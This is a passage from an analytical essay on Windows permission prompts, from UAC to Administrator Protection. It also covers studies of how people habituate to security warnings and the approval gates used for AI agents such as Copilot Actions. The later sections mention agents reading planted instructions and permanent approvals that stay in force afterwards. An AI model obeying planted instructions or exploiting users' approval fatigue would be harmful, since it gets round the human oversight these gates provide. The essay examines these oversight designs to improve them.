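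These changes weakened security very little. A standard user can't do any damage by reading a firewall setting, and a person who has just agreed to run an installer has already made the decision that matters.

### The slider and its default

Vista in effect offered two settings for UAC, on and off. Windows 7 replaced them with a four-position slider, which Microsoft's January 2009 blog post *User Account Control (UAC)* describes.

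The top position, "Always notify", prompted for every elevation, as Vista had. The next position down, the new default, prompted when other companies' programs requested administrator rights, but not when the user changed Windows settings. The third was the same as the default except that it showed the prompt on the ordinary desktop instead of the secure desktop. Microsoft included it for computers whose video drivers made switching to the secure desktop slow, but warned that the secure desktop protected the user's answer from interference by other programs.

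The bottom position, "Never notify", turned UAC off completely, so administrators who only wanted to stop the prompts ended up running every program they started with full rights. It also disabled virtualization and Internet Explorer's protected mode, which had limited what an attacker could do with a compromised browser.

Microsoft didn't have to give every program full rights when users turned off the prompts. Windows 7 also had a policy setting called "Elevate without prompting", which wasn't on the UAC slider. Under this policy, programs that declared a need for administrator rights got them without a prompt, and all other programs, such as a browser or a word processor, ran with standard rights. This is much weaker than UAC with prompts, because a malicious program could simply declare that it needed administrator rights, but it is better than giving every program full rights.

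Microsoft based its choice of default partly on a test. DeVaan describes two groups of ordinary users who ran an early version of Windows 7, one with "Always notify" and the other with the proposed default. People found the prompts irritating if they saw more than two in a session. More than two prompts appeared in about 15% of sessions (one in 6.7) with "Always notify" and about 4% (one in 24) with the new default.

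Microsoft also found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often Windows Defender, its anti-spyware program, had removed malicious software from participants' computers. DeVaan treated this as support for the new default.

The test is convincing about irritation but much less so about security. DeVaan did not say how large the groups were or how long the test ran. Infections are rare, so a small study would probably miss a difference. If one computer in 100 picked up a malicious program, two groups of 500 would have about five infections each. Defender also counts only the malicious software it detects. The test measured whether such software reached the computer, while the change in the default mostly affected what it could do once it was running, so two groups with the same number of infections could suffer very different damage.

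Nor did the test measure whether people answered the remaining prompts more carefully, which was the main reason for having fewer of them.

### Auto-elevation

Under the new default, Windows could skip the prompt for its own settings because of a mechanism called auto-elevation. When certain built-in programs request administrator rights, Windows grants them without asking the user. When an administrator opens Task Manager, for example, it runs with the full token, just as if the user had approved a prompt.

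Auto-elevation and the redesign of tasks look much alike to the user, since both remove a prompt. Redesign follows the principle of least privilege, because the task no longer uses administrator rights, but auto-elevation makes an exception to that principle by giving the program full administrator rights.

Windows checks several conditions before it elevates a program in this way. The program must carry the digital signature that Microsoft uses for parts of Windows, so Microsoft's other products don't qualify. It must also be in one of a few directories that standard users can't change. An ordinary program also needs an auto-elevation entry in its manifest, unless it is on a short list of exceptions built into Windows. Other kinds of component have further conditions.

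Windows 7 still prompted before running some of its own components, such as the command prompt, with administrator rights. Russinovich explains that Microsoft asked whether an outside developer could come to depend on administrator rights, by accident or with very little effort, if a component elevated silently. The command prompt failed this test because it can run anyone's scripts. Most people also have no need to run it with administrator rights.

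The test concerns honest developers who might take a shortcut, not attackers. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) acknowledges that malicious software can exploit auto-elevation to gain administrator rights without the user's consent. Russinovich conceded this in 2009, but argued that the default was no less secure than "Always notify", because malicious software could also get administrator rights through the prompts. That is an argument that the prompts were weak, but even a weak prompt gives a suspicious user a chance to refuse, which silent elevation does not.

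### The dispute over the beta

While Windows 7 was still in testing, critics showed that a program could turn UAC off without the user noticing. This was possible because the UAC level was itself a Windows setting, and the new default no longer prompted for changes to Windows settings.

DeVaan at first defended the design, arguing that nobody had shown a way for malicious software to get onto a computer without consent, so there was no vulnerability by Microsoft's definition. He added that UAC was most useful before people installed software. It had only a limited effect on malicious programs already running, since cleverly written ones would avoid anything that needed elevation.

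Many commenters on the post accepted most of this but wanted Windows to prompt whenever anything tried to change the UAC level. Most people would change the level once at most, so the extra prompt would hardly add to anyone's irritation. One commenter compared it to having a son's friend in the house. The friend could take a drink from the fridge without asking, but the commenter would want to know if he tried to take the lock off the bedroom door.

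Microsoft gave in within days. In *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, it announced that the UAC control panel would run as an elevated process, which it had already planned as a bug fix, and that any change to the UAC level would require confirmation. It compared the level to a password, which people can usually change only by entering the old one.

The critics were right, for a reason that applies to other systems too. Unlike most settings, one that controls the prompts affects every later request. Mistakenly approving a change to it is worse than mistakenly approving almost any single program, so the change should require a prompt even in a system designed to show fewer prompts.

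### No exemption list for users

Windows 7 exempted Microsoft's programs from prompts but still gave users no way to exempt other programs. The people who asked for that option usually had to approve the same program every day.

Russinovich understood the annoyance and accepted that some of these programs might legitimately need administrator rights. But Microsoft still worried that developers would have their installers add programs to the list instead of fixing them, so it preferred to keep working with developers until their programs ran with standard rights.

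One objection is that Microsoft had just excused itself from the same pressure. Russinovich answered that the prompts had never put pressure on Microsoft, which already wanted Windows to work for standard users because its customers did. The prompts only added a click, and he thought most people didn't read the dialog anyway.

This argument has some merit. Microsoft did redesign many tasks for Windows 7, and it would have made little sense to annoy customers in order to change its own behavior. But other software companies also get complaints from customers, and Fathi's figures suggest that they had responded faster than Microsoft had. Once its own programs could elevate without a prompt, Microsoft had less reason to finish the redesign.

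The refusal also burdened users, which Microsoft accepted to change developers' habits. If a company had closed or had no interest in updating an old program, users' annoyance would not get the program fixed. The people who depended on it kept approving the same request every day, which got them used to clicking yes.

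## Administrator Protection in Windows 11

Administrator Protection is an optional feature of Windows 11 that runs an administrator's elevated programs under a separate account and asks the user to approve nearly every elevation. Holdsworth announced it for Microsoft in *Administrator protection on Windows 11* (2024). The feature reverses two of Microsoft's earlier decisions. In Vista, a program that an administrator elevated still ran under that person's own account and read the same settings as their other programs. In Windows 7, some built-in programs elevated without a prompt.

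### From sign-in to the end of a task

Suppose an administrator installs the photo program again, this time with Administrator Protection on. At sign-in, Windows gives the administrator a token with reduced rights. It does not yet create the full token that UAC would have created at sign-in and held in reserve.

When the installer requests administrator rights, Windows prompts the user to approve the request and verify their identity with Windows Hello, a sign-in system that accepts a face, a fingerprint or a PIN.

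Windows then uses a hidden administrator account. A member of MORSE, a Microsoft team that reviews the security of new features, describes the account in *Evolving the Windows User Model* (2025), published under the name spoofy. Windows creates the account the first time the user elevates a program, and would name it admin_BobFoo for a user named BobFoo. The account belongs to the administrators' group and has its own profile, the files and settings Windows keeps for each user. It has no password, and only certain system processes can log on to it, which should keep out both people and malicious programs.

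Windows uses this account to create a full token and gives that token to the installer. When the installer closes, Windows destroys the token, according to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026). The hidden account stays on the computer, but the next program that needs administrator rights has to get a new token, which the user has to approve.

### How it differs from UAC

For someone with an administrator account, the two designs compare as follows under their default settings.

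| | UAC | Administrator Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the elevated program | The user's own | A hidden administrator account linked to the user |
| What elevated and ordinary programs share | The user's profile | No common profile |
| How the user answers | Yes or no | Face, fingerprint or PIN |
| Silent elevation | Yes, for certain built-in programs | Almost none |
| How long the rights last | Until the process ends, with a full token in reserve from login onward | Until the process ends, when Windows destroys the token |

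The separate account matters most because it removes the shared profile through which malicious software could influence an elevated program under UAC. MORSE tested 79 known ways around UAC, and Administrator Protection fully or partly blocked all but one. The result is strong, but "partly" could mean very different degrees of blocking, and testing known methods can't show how well the feature resists new ones.

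This arrangement is much like the separate administrator account that Russinovich and Johansson recommended for Vista, except that Windows manages it, so nobody has to switch accounts. People who already work that way would probably gain little, since Microsoft's developer guidance compares the new feature to the way standard users already elevate programs with someone else's password.

The two designs differ least in how long the rights last. Another reader pointed out that UAC, too, gives administrator rights only to the program the user approves. Nilanjana Ganguly of Microsoft replied that the new feature discards the token as soon as the task is complete. But Windows discards it when the process ends, which may be much later. A third reader described opening a command prompt as administrator and running many commands in it. A single approval would cover all of those commands, because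 Windows asks for approval before it creates a token, not each time a program uses one. So Holdsworth's statement that the feature requires authorization "for every administrative task" is too strong. The feature improves security between tasks, when no full token is available for an attacker to misuse.

Microsoft wants programs to elevate for smaller pieces of work. As in Vista, that depends on how developers divide up their programs.

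Microsoft has removed nearly all silent elevation. By spoofy's count, 23 programs lost it, as did roughly 92 programming interfaces that other software could use to request administrative work. The developer guidance describes the removal as complete, but spoofy mentions an exception for certain startup entries that only an administrator can change.

Windows Hello checks who is approving, as a password does, but it may not share the weakness of Vista's credential prompt, which malicious software could imitate. In its published criteria for security updates, Microsoft says its goal is that an attacker can't "spoof, phish, or breach" Hello credentials, and commits to fixing flaws that defeat that goal. Users and administrators can replace Hello with a yes-or-no prompt, which is easier to answer but doesn't check the person's identity.

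### What it costs users

Without a shared profile, elevated programs no longer pick up the user's settings. In an example from the developer guidance, someone who sets Notepad to dark theme has to set it again in the elevated Notepad. Saved sign-ins are likely to be missing too, because a program that keeps them in the user's profile won't find them in the hidden one when elevated.

Misplaced files are a bigger nuisance. If an elevated program saves a letter in Documents, the letter goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder instead of the user's own. Microsoft warns that the user may have to run the program elevated again to open it. A misplaced file can therefore give someone a reason to run a text editor with administrator rights every time they need that file.

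Some software doesn't work properly with Administrator Protection on. Microsoft does not support running Visual Studio, its own programming tool, with administrator rights while the feature is on. Most of the problems are minor, but a few can block a programmer's work. For example, extensions installed for the programmer's own account are missing when Visual Studio runs with those rights. Microsoft also warns that some programs installed with elevation may not start after the user turns the feature off, and may need reinstalling.

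Microsoft also told developers that users might see more prompts without auto-elevation. spoofy expected more prompts too, "though many fewer than the Vista days", because Microsoft had since removed many of the needs for elevation. Neither Microsoft nor spoofy estimated the size of the increase.

Early users reported some of these interruptions in comments on Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*. Software from AMD, Logitech and Intel requested elevation when they signed in. One person got an error and couldn't sign in to an existing account after turning the feature on, although a new administrator account worked. These anecdotes from enthusiasts don't show how common the problems are.

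### From announcement to release

Microsoft mentioned the feature in early October 2024 in *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 27718 Canary Channel* (2024), the notes for a test version of Windows in which it was off by default. In a fuller announcement on November 19, Holdsworth gave the goal of turning it on by default "very soon". Microsoft repeated that goal in May 2025.

The feature then appeared in *October 28, 2025—KB5067036 (OS Builds 26200.7019 and 26100.7019) Preview* (2025), Microsoft's notes for an optional update. On November 17, Microsoft changed the notes to say that the feature would arrive at a future date. In January 2026, the company updated its developer guidance to explain that it had found a reliability problem and disabled the feature for everyone, including testers.

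*Hardening administrative actions* (Ajmani, 2026) reports that a preview of Administrator Protection was available again by April 2026. It also describes changes to UAC itself that make it harder for a program to elevate without the user's consent. Those changes apply whether or not Administrator Protection is on.

Microsoft began a gradual wider release of Administrator Protection on August 27, 2026, with an optional update that previewed the September security update. The feature works on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, but not yet on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops. For the cloud-hosted desktops, Microsoft advises companies to give people standard accounts.

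Administrator Protection is still off by default in version 26H2, the 2026 annual release of Windows 11, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026), dated September 29. Someone has to enable it, for example through Intune, a service many companies use to manage their computers. But two commenters on Brink's tutorial reported that the August update had turned it on without permission, in one case on a family member's computer.

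### Whether it is a security boundary

Microsoft has changed its position on whether Administrator Protection is a security boundary, the kind of separation it had declined to promise for UAC. In 2024 Holdsworth called the feature "a new security boundary with our support to fix any reported security bugs". But Microsoft wrote in *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), the notes for the update that began the release, that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary". The notes instead describe it as hardening Windows against attempts to gain administrator rights, and give no reason for the change.

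Microsoft's documentation has changed in the same direction. Holdsworth had written that the hidden account helps stop malware from compromising elevated programs, "thus making elevation a security boundary". The current documentation makes the same claim about malware but leaves out that conclusion.

The wording affects which bugs Microsoft commits to fixing. Under its criteria, a flaw normally qualifies for a security update if it is serious enough and defeats a boundary or one of the security features that Microsoft has committed to maintain. UAC is on a separate list of features with no such commitment. Microsoft last revised the criteria in October 2024, before Holdsworth's announcement, and they don't mention Administrator Protection. But they do list the separation between user accounts as a boundary, and the new feature relies on a separate account, so some flaws in it might qualify.

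Outside testers have found flaws in Administrator Protection that Microsoft has since fixed, according to Petri's *Researchers Disclose Design Flaws in Windows 11 Administrator Protection* and STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026). So in practice, Microsoft has treated the feature more seriously than its formal position on UAC would require. But the 2026 wording leaves Microsoft freer to postpone a fix than Holdsworth's promise did.

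### What it does about prompt fatigue

Administrator Protection can help people who approve everything, but only against some attacks. If malicious software is already running under the user's account when the user elevates a legitimate installer, the separate account makes it harder for that software to take over the installer, whether or not the user read the prompt. But if the malicious software requests administrator rights itself and the user approves, it gets its own full token, and the separate account helps little. Users can also approve a program without knowing that it will load malicious code, as spoofy acknowledged.

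Removing auto-elevation protects careless users less, because they will probably approve the new requests too. It also brings back prompts for harmless built-in tools. If someone who got 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, now gets 200 more, all harmless, the dangerous share falls from 1% to about 0.8%. This small drop gives people slightly less reason to read each prompt. Some of the new prompts may reveal attacks that would previously have been silent, which would raise the dangerous share.

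It is unclear whether Windows Hello makes people more careful. Typing a PIN takes longer than clicking Yes, and the delay may give someone time to notice that the prompt is for something they didn't start. But people can also type a PIN out of habit, and touching a fingerprint reader is hardly more work than a click. The extra effort could even lead to broader approvals. Someone tired of entering a PIN might leave an elevated command prompt open all day, so that one approval covers every command they run in it.

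The number of prompts could also fall for a better reason, if developers change their programs as they did after Vista. Microsoft is again telling them to avoid elevation where they can. But nearly everyone who bought Vista saw its prompts, while Administrator Protection is off by default. Until that changes, a hardware company whose software requests administrator rights at every sign-in will get few complaints, so it has less reason to fix the software quickly.

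Microsoft doesn't appear to have published any data on how people respond to the new prompts. Holdsworth's announcement, spoofy's post, the developer guidance and the current documentation contain no prompt counts, approval rates or catch rates. For Vista, by contrast, Fathi published figures on how often people saw prompts and how often they approved them. Without at least a catch rate, there is no way to tell whether people who have to scan a fingerprint refuse more malicious programs than people who only have to click yes.

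## Experiments on repeated security warnings

Studies of other dialogs, such as browser warnings, cookie notices and phone permissions, come closer than Microsoft's UAC figures to showing how many dangerous requests people refuse. In some, researchers planted dangerous requests, and in another they counted responses to warnings that were nearly always correct. People turned back at more than 90% of one kind of warning but at fewer than a third of another.

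### Three reasons for clicking through

Someone who approves a dangerous request may not have noticed the part that made it dangerous, perhaps because they clicked before reading. They may have read that part without understanding it. For example, a misspelled publisher's name means little to someone who doesn't know why the name matters. Or they may have understood the warning but decided that heeding it wasn't worth the effort, which Herley argued is often the sensible choice.

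The remedy depends on why people ignore a warning. If they don't notice it, the dialog has to be hard to answer without looking at it. If they don't understand it, the dialog needs a clearer explanation, or the designer should stop asking them to decide something they can't judge. If heeding the warning takes more effort than it is worth, the designer should remove false alarms or make the safe choice easier. A dialog that takes longer to answer may help people who don't notice warnings, but it gives people who find warnings a waste of time another reason to think so.

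Researchers can't tell from a click alone which reason applied, so they have to infer it from other evidence, such as where people looked, how quickly they answered and what they remembered afterward.

### Consent out of habit

People may accept a dialog because it looks like others they have always had to accept. In *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite requests and button labels that pointed to a voluntary decision both made people less likely to consent. The effect of politeness was contrary to earlier findings in social psychology. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it resembled a software license agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that license agreements had habituated people to accepting such dialogs blindly.

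The experiment had so many real users that the effect of the wording is hard to doubt, but the explanation is less certain. A dialog that looks like a license agreement also suggests that anyone who refuses can't use the software, so some people may have read it and believed they had no choice.

A later experiment gives better evidence that people were not choosing what they wanted. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) tested cookie notices on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a default button agreed to more uses of their data than the control group. They were also less able to recall their choice and regretted it more often. An agent product could probably raise its approval rate the same way, by making approval look like the normal way to continue, without users getting any better at judging the agent's actions.

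### Attention over days and weeks

Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, looked for habituation in the brains of 25 people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity across the brain. In a second experiment, they tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers. In both experiments, people habituated less to warnings that kept changing their appearance than to ordinary ones. But the scans came from a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention returns after a night's rest.

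For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days, at the same time each day. The participants saw 260 images a day, including 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed. The changes included a red background, a warning symbol and two kinds of movement. An eye tracker counted how often each person's gaze came to rest on a new point. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The changing warnings held attention better, but they produced no greater recovery from one day to the next.

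The participants in the scanner rated how severe each warning seemed, but they had nothing to lose by ignoring one. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students used their own phones for three weeks. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store they believed was run by outsiders. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules.

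The students saw about five permission warnings a day, and more than a third of these contained a forbidden permission that the researchers had planted. At first, students rejected 87% of the planted requests. After three weeks, this catch rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings changed.

Lack of understanding is unlikely to explain the decline. The students had passed the quiz, and in a final survey they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Changing a warning's appearance did not make rejecting an app easier, so the 21-point gap between the two groups probably reflects how often students noticed the forbidden permission. The 11-point fall among students with changing warnings is harder to explain. They may have become less attentive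 despite the changes, or grown tired of looking for another app.

The students' catch rate of 55% after three weeks is still much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test with planted commands, but their task was far easier because they knew exactly which four permissions to look for and dangerous requests were common. The decline in their catch rate is more relevant to AI agents than the rate itself. Five warnings a day were enough to produce the decline, so users may stop paying attention even if an agent asks for approval only a few times a day.

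### Habituation that spreads to new warnings

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 people recruited online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notification reported their score, and they had to click to continue. A security warning, apparently triggered by the picture's source website, replaced one of these notifications. Some people got the warning after their first picture, before seeing any notifications, and others got it after fourteen notifications.

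One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked almost the same as the score notification. The published odds imply that about 25% of people granted this request when it came first, and about 46% after fourteen notifications. Approval of a request to install a browser add-on, which also resembled the notification, rose from about 25% to 39%, a barely statistically significant increase. The fourteen notifications had no significant effect on responses to two other dialogs, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet that contained code, which looked quite different from the notification.

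To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a duck instead of a warning. People responded to the picture no faster after fourteen notifications than at the start, which suggests that tiredness was not the cause. The researchers acknowledged that participants might instead have learned where to click or become absorbed in the task. Either would still be a security problem, but if people had learned where to click, moving the buttons might help more than changing the colors.

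In a 2025 paper also called *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues report two field experiments and another fMRI study. They again found that habituation spread from notifications to warnings, and that it spread less if the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. They also argue that habituation can spread even when people consciously know the difference between the two. If so, teaching people to tell them apart won't be enough.

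This is a good reason to be wary of using one dialog for everything an agent does. If a request to run a harmless test looks just like a request to delete a team's remote branches, users who approve tests all day may be learning to approve deletions too. None of these experiments involved agents, but they support making requests for high-impact actions look different and require a different response from the user.

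### Warnings that people heed

Field data from browsers are much more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how users responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome, most of them shown in May and June 2013. The data came from users who had agreed to share it. The table gives the proportion of warnings that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
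|---|---|---|
| Site may contain malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be trying to steal information (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity (certificate warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For the first two kinds, these figures approximate the catch rate. Both browsers used the same list of dangerous sites, and Akhawe and Felt considered its false alarms negligible, so nearly everyone who turned back was right to do so. Ordinary users who had received no instructions about what to look for caught between 77% and 93% of the dangerous sites.

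Certificate warnings are much less reliable. They can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has made a mistake. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings. They write that it may be "safe and rational" to click through such warnings, but that people could learn to treat every certificate warning as a false alarm.

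The large gap between Firefox and Chrome for certificate warnings may partly reflect differences between the browsers rather than more careful Firefox users. By default, Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. If someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate but visits another nine times, Firefox records one refusal and one click-through, a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome records one refusal and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, and Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. The Firefox figure is also less certain because it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings shown to users of test versions.

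The same problem affects comparisons between AI agents. When a product lets users set allow rules, many routine approvals don't appear in its records, so its approval rate may be lower than a competitor's even if its users are no more careful.

Some results suggest that people used the information in front of them. Chrome described the specific certificate problem in the main text of the warning, and click-through ranged from 57% for expired certificates to 82% for certificates from an issuer that the browser didn't trust. Firefox described the problem only in a second dialog, where people confirmed their choice about 80% to 88% of the time for all the common errors. People clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so if an agent's prompt puts the consequences of an action behind a link, most users will probably never see them.

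Technical knowledge didn't always make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for those on Windows. Linux users face less malicious software, but that doesn't protect them from a site that tricks them into giving away a password. Expert programmers may therefore not review an agent's actions especially carefully either.

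Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation. People who clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings usually took less time than people who turned back. Users clicked through the most common error faster and more often than other errors. That fits fatigue, though people may also have learned, correctly, that this error was usually harmless.

These results conflict with earlier laboratory studies, in which people ignored most certificate warnings. Browser makers had since improved their warnings, and people may also be less careful in a laboratory. In one of the studies, by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Experiments that plant dangerous requests may therefore underestimate how careful people are when their own computers are at risk.

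Browser warnings have advantages that agent prompts lack. The warnings about malicious software were reliable and rare. Chrome users who saw any got fewer than three on average in about five weeks. Heeding one usually meant giving up only a single web page. An agent's requests are usually harmless, and refusing one may hold up work the user asked for.

### Dialogs that force people to look

Designers can also make people deal with a dialog's most important line before they can respond. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of doing this on people hired online to review games. One game appeared to need a Microsoft program, and a realistic imitation of a Windows installation dialog asked for permission to install it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. In the strictest version, people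 had to type the publisher's name before they could install the program.

| What people did | Ordinary dialog | Had to type the name |
|---|---|---|
| Installed from Microsoft | 64 of 101 (63%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |
| Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | 53 of 87 (61%) | 31 of 96 (32%) |
| Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and couldn't identify the publisher afterward | 44 of 87 (51%) | 8 of 96 (8%) |
| Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and could identify the publisher afterward | 9 of 87 (10%) | 23 of 96 (24%) |

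With the ordinary dialog, people were about as likely to install from the fake publisher as from the real one, and most of those who installed from the fake one couldn't identify it afterward. Requiring people to type the publisher's name halved installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected installations from the real one.

But 24% of the people who had to type the name still installed the program and could identify the fake publisher afterward, so forcing them to look was not enough. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. That misunderstanding of the risk calls for a better explanation.

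A second experiment, with a game that asked for access to every file on the computer, was less encouraging. Typing cut approvals of this request from 41 of 81 people to 2 of 28, but it also cut approvals of a harmless request from 47 of 82 to 7 of 30. Much of the effect may therefore have come from people giving up. A ten-second delay worked no better than a five-second one at separating the harmful request from the harmless one.

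In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether the designs still worked after people had seen them repeatedly. They paid people to dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. Halfway through, one line of the dialog changed to say that pressing No would end the task early. With the ordinary dialog, only 14% pressed No the first time the changed line appeared. Bright colors had worked fairly well with people who saw them once, but here they barely helped, at 15%. About 74% of those who had to type the line pressed No, as did 58% of those who had to move the mouse across the text before answering.

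A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), varied how many dialogs people saw before the line changed. With the ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. It also weakened some of the designs that only imposed a delay, but not the two that made people interact with the text itself.

For agent prompts, this evidence supports making people interact with the important detail more than it supports making them wait or click twice. Choosing that detail is difficult. An installer's publisher fits on one line, but the danger in an agent's command may depend on several things, such as which files it deletes, where they are and who else needs them. Someone who has to type the name of a remote branch will probably notice the name, but may not know that a colleague is using the branch.

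### Whether the effort is worth it

Forcing users to move the mouse across the text added three or four seconds to each dialog, even after practice. That delay is reasonable for an occasional high-impact action, but over 100 prompts in a session it adds up to five minutes or more, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests.

If people ignore warnings partly because reading them isn't worth the effort, higher stakes should make them read more carefully. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,236 people. It first reran part of the 2014 experiment and confirmed that repetition made people miss the change, and that making them move the mouse across the text helped them notice it. It then added a small bonus for each correct answer, while a wrong answer wiped out everything the person had earned so far. People made fewer mistakes when they could lose money, and larger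 bonuses had a greater effect than smaller ones.

So inattention is partly a choice, since people who are used to a dialog can still pay attention to it if they have enough reason to. This only partly supports Herley's argument, because habituation still affected people who stood to lose money. Answering the dialogs was also the whole job in this experiment, so a programmer who is thinking about something else may respond less to the same incentive.

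Annoyance can also affect the decision. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) summarizes research on phone security notifications, which found that people who were more afraid than irritated were more likely to follow the advice, and those who were more irritated were more likely to reject it. This is another drawback of harmless prompts, which irritate people without giving them anything to fear.

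Busse and colleagues also found that people became slightly more careful after their first loss, at least for a short time. Participants lost the money immediately, so they could connect the loss with the answer that caused it. Users of AI agents may not get such quick feedback. Someone who approves the deletion of a shared branch may not learn of the mistake until a colleague looks for the missing work, and may have approved many more requests by then.

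## Approval gates in Windows 11 and in OpenAI's browser agent

In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI both released test versions of AI agents with approval gates. In Windows 11, the operating system prompts the user for approval before an agent opens their personal files, whereas in Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, the language model usually decided when an action needed approval.

### A separate account for the agent

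Microsoft's agent for Windows is Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through a person's programs to do jobs like organizing files or sending email. Microsoft described the agent's safeguards in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). On November 17, 2025, Microsoft began giving the agent to people who test early versions of Windows (*Copilot on Windows*, 2025).

Copilot Actions runs under a separate standard account that Windows creates for the agent. Windows can therefore keep the user's files from the agent, as it can between two people who share a computer. This goes further than UAC, which still lets a user's programs read all of that person's documents. Administrator Protection also relies on a separate account, but that account has more rights than the user's ordinary programs, while the agent's has fewer.

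The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop. It can operate programs there while the user does something else, and it sees little of what the user is doing. Microsoft says that the workspace is built on recognized security boundaries and that the company will defend them, a commitment it never made for UAC elevation.

Separate accounts also let a company distinguish an employee's actions from those of the employee's agent afterward. In *Ignite 2025* (2025), Microsoft describes "agent connectors", which let an agent use a particular tool, such as File Explorer or the Settings app. A part of Windows checks where each request to a connector came from, applies the permissions and logs every interaction, though the log helps only after any damage has occurred.

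These features are all off by default. Microsoft's main documentation, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), explains that only an administrator can turn them on, but that the setting then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

### Asking for the user's files

Microsoft's original plan was less strict about files. In October 2025 it said that during the preview Copilot Actions would have access to folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, and would need authorization only for data elsewhere. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that Microsoft revised its documentation on December 5, after a news site asked about this. Newer test versions of Windows require the user's consent before an agent can open those folders.

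The request covers six folders: Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos. Windows displays the dialog, and the user can always allow access, have Windows ask every time, or choose "Not now". The user can change the answer later on each agent's settings page, which also offers "Never allow". Connectors have their own permissions, so a user can let an agent search for files without letting it change Windows settings.

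The user has to share all six folders or none. Someone who wants help sorting photos must also give the agent access to any tax returns in Documents, and the documentation describes this as read and write access. The same page lists the principle that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to six folders meets none of these three criteria.

Avoiding prompt fatigue isn't a very convincing reason for the single request. Windows can save the answers, so asking about each folder separately would add at most five prompts per agent for someone who chose a permanent answer each time.

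The option to allow access permanently is more defensible. Microsoft refused to add an exemption list to UAC because it wanted to keep pressure on developers to redesign their programs. That reason doesn't apply here, since no redesign would let an agent organize files without access to them. But a permanent approval stays in force even if the agent later reads planted instructions, a risk Microsoft warns about. A user who had chosen "Always allow" for a harmless task would not be asked again about those folders.

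As of December 2025, the dialog let users approve permanently with one click, but to refuse permanently they had to find the agent's settings page. Windows Latest expected Microsoft to replace "Not now" with "Never allow". Until then, an agent that kept needing files could presumably keep bringing up the dialog, and some people would choose "Always allow" just to stop it.

If the user has chosen "Never allow", Windows denies the agent's requests for the six folders without showing a prompt. The agent can still open folders that every account on the computer can read, and by default it can use any program installed for all users.

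### What happens after the agent has the files

Permission to read a file doesn't determine what the agent may do with its contents. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent searches a computer for receipts, extracts the details, fills in an expense report and submits it. Windows prompts the user to approve access to the files, but whether anyone checks the report before it goes to the employer depends on the agent.

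Microsoft says Copilot Actions "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps or important decisions, and that users can watch its progress and take over at any time. Microsoft doesn't list the steps that require approval or report how often the agent asks for it. The documentation sets a much stricter goal, that users should "approve all queries for user data as well as actions taken". Windows doesn't meet that goal, because Microsoft promises a prompt only the first time an agent requests something sensitive. If it did, sorting a folder of photos could take hundreds of prompts.

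### Limits that don't depend on an answer

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which restrict agents without requiring anyone to read a prompt. A developer or an IT department lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. Microsoft has since made MXC generally available.

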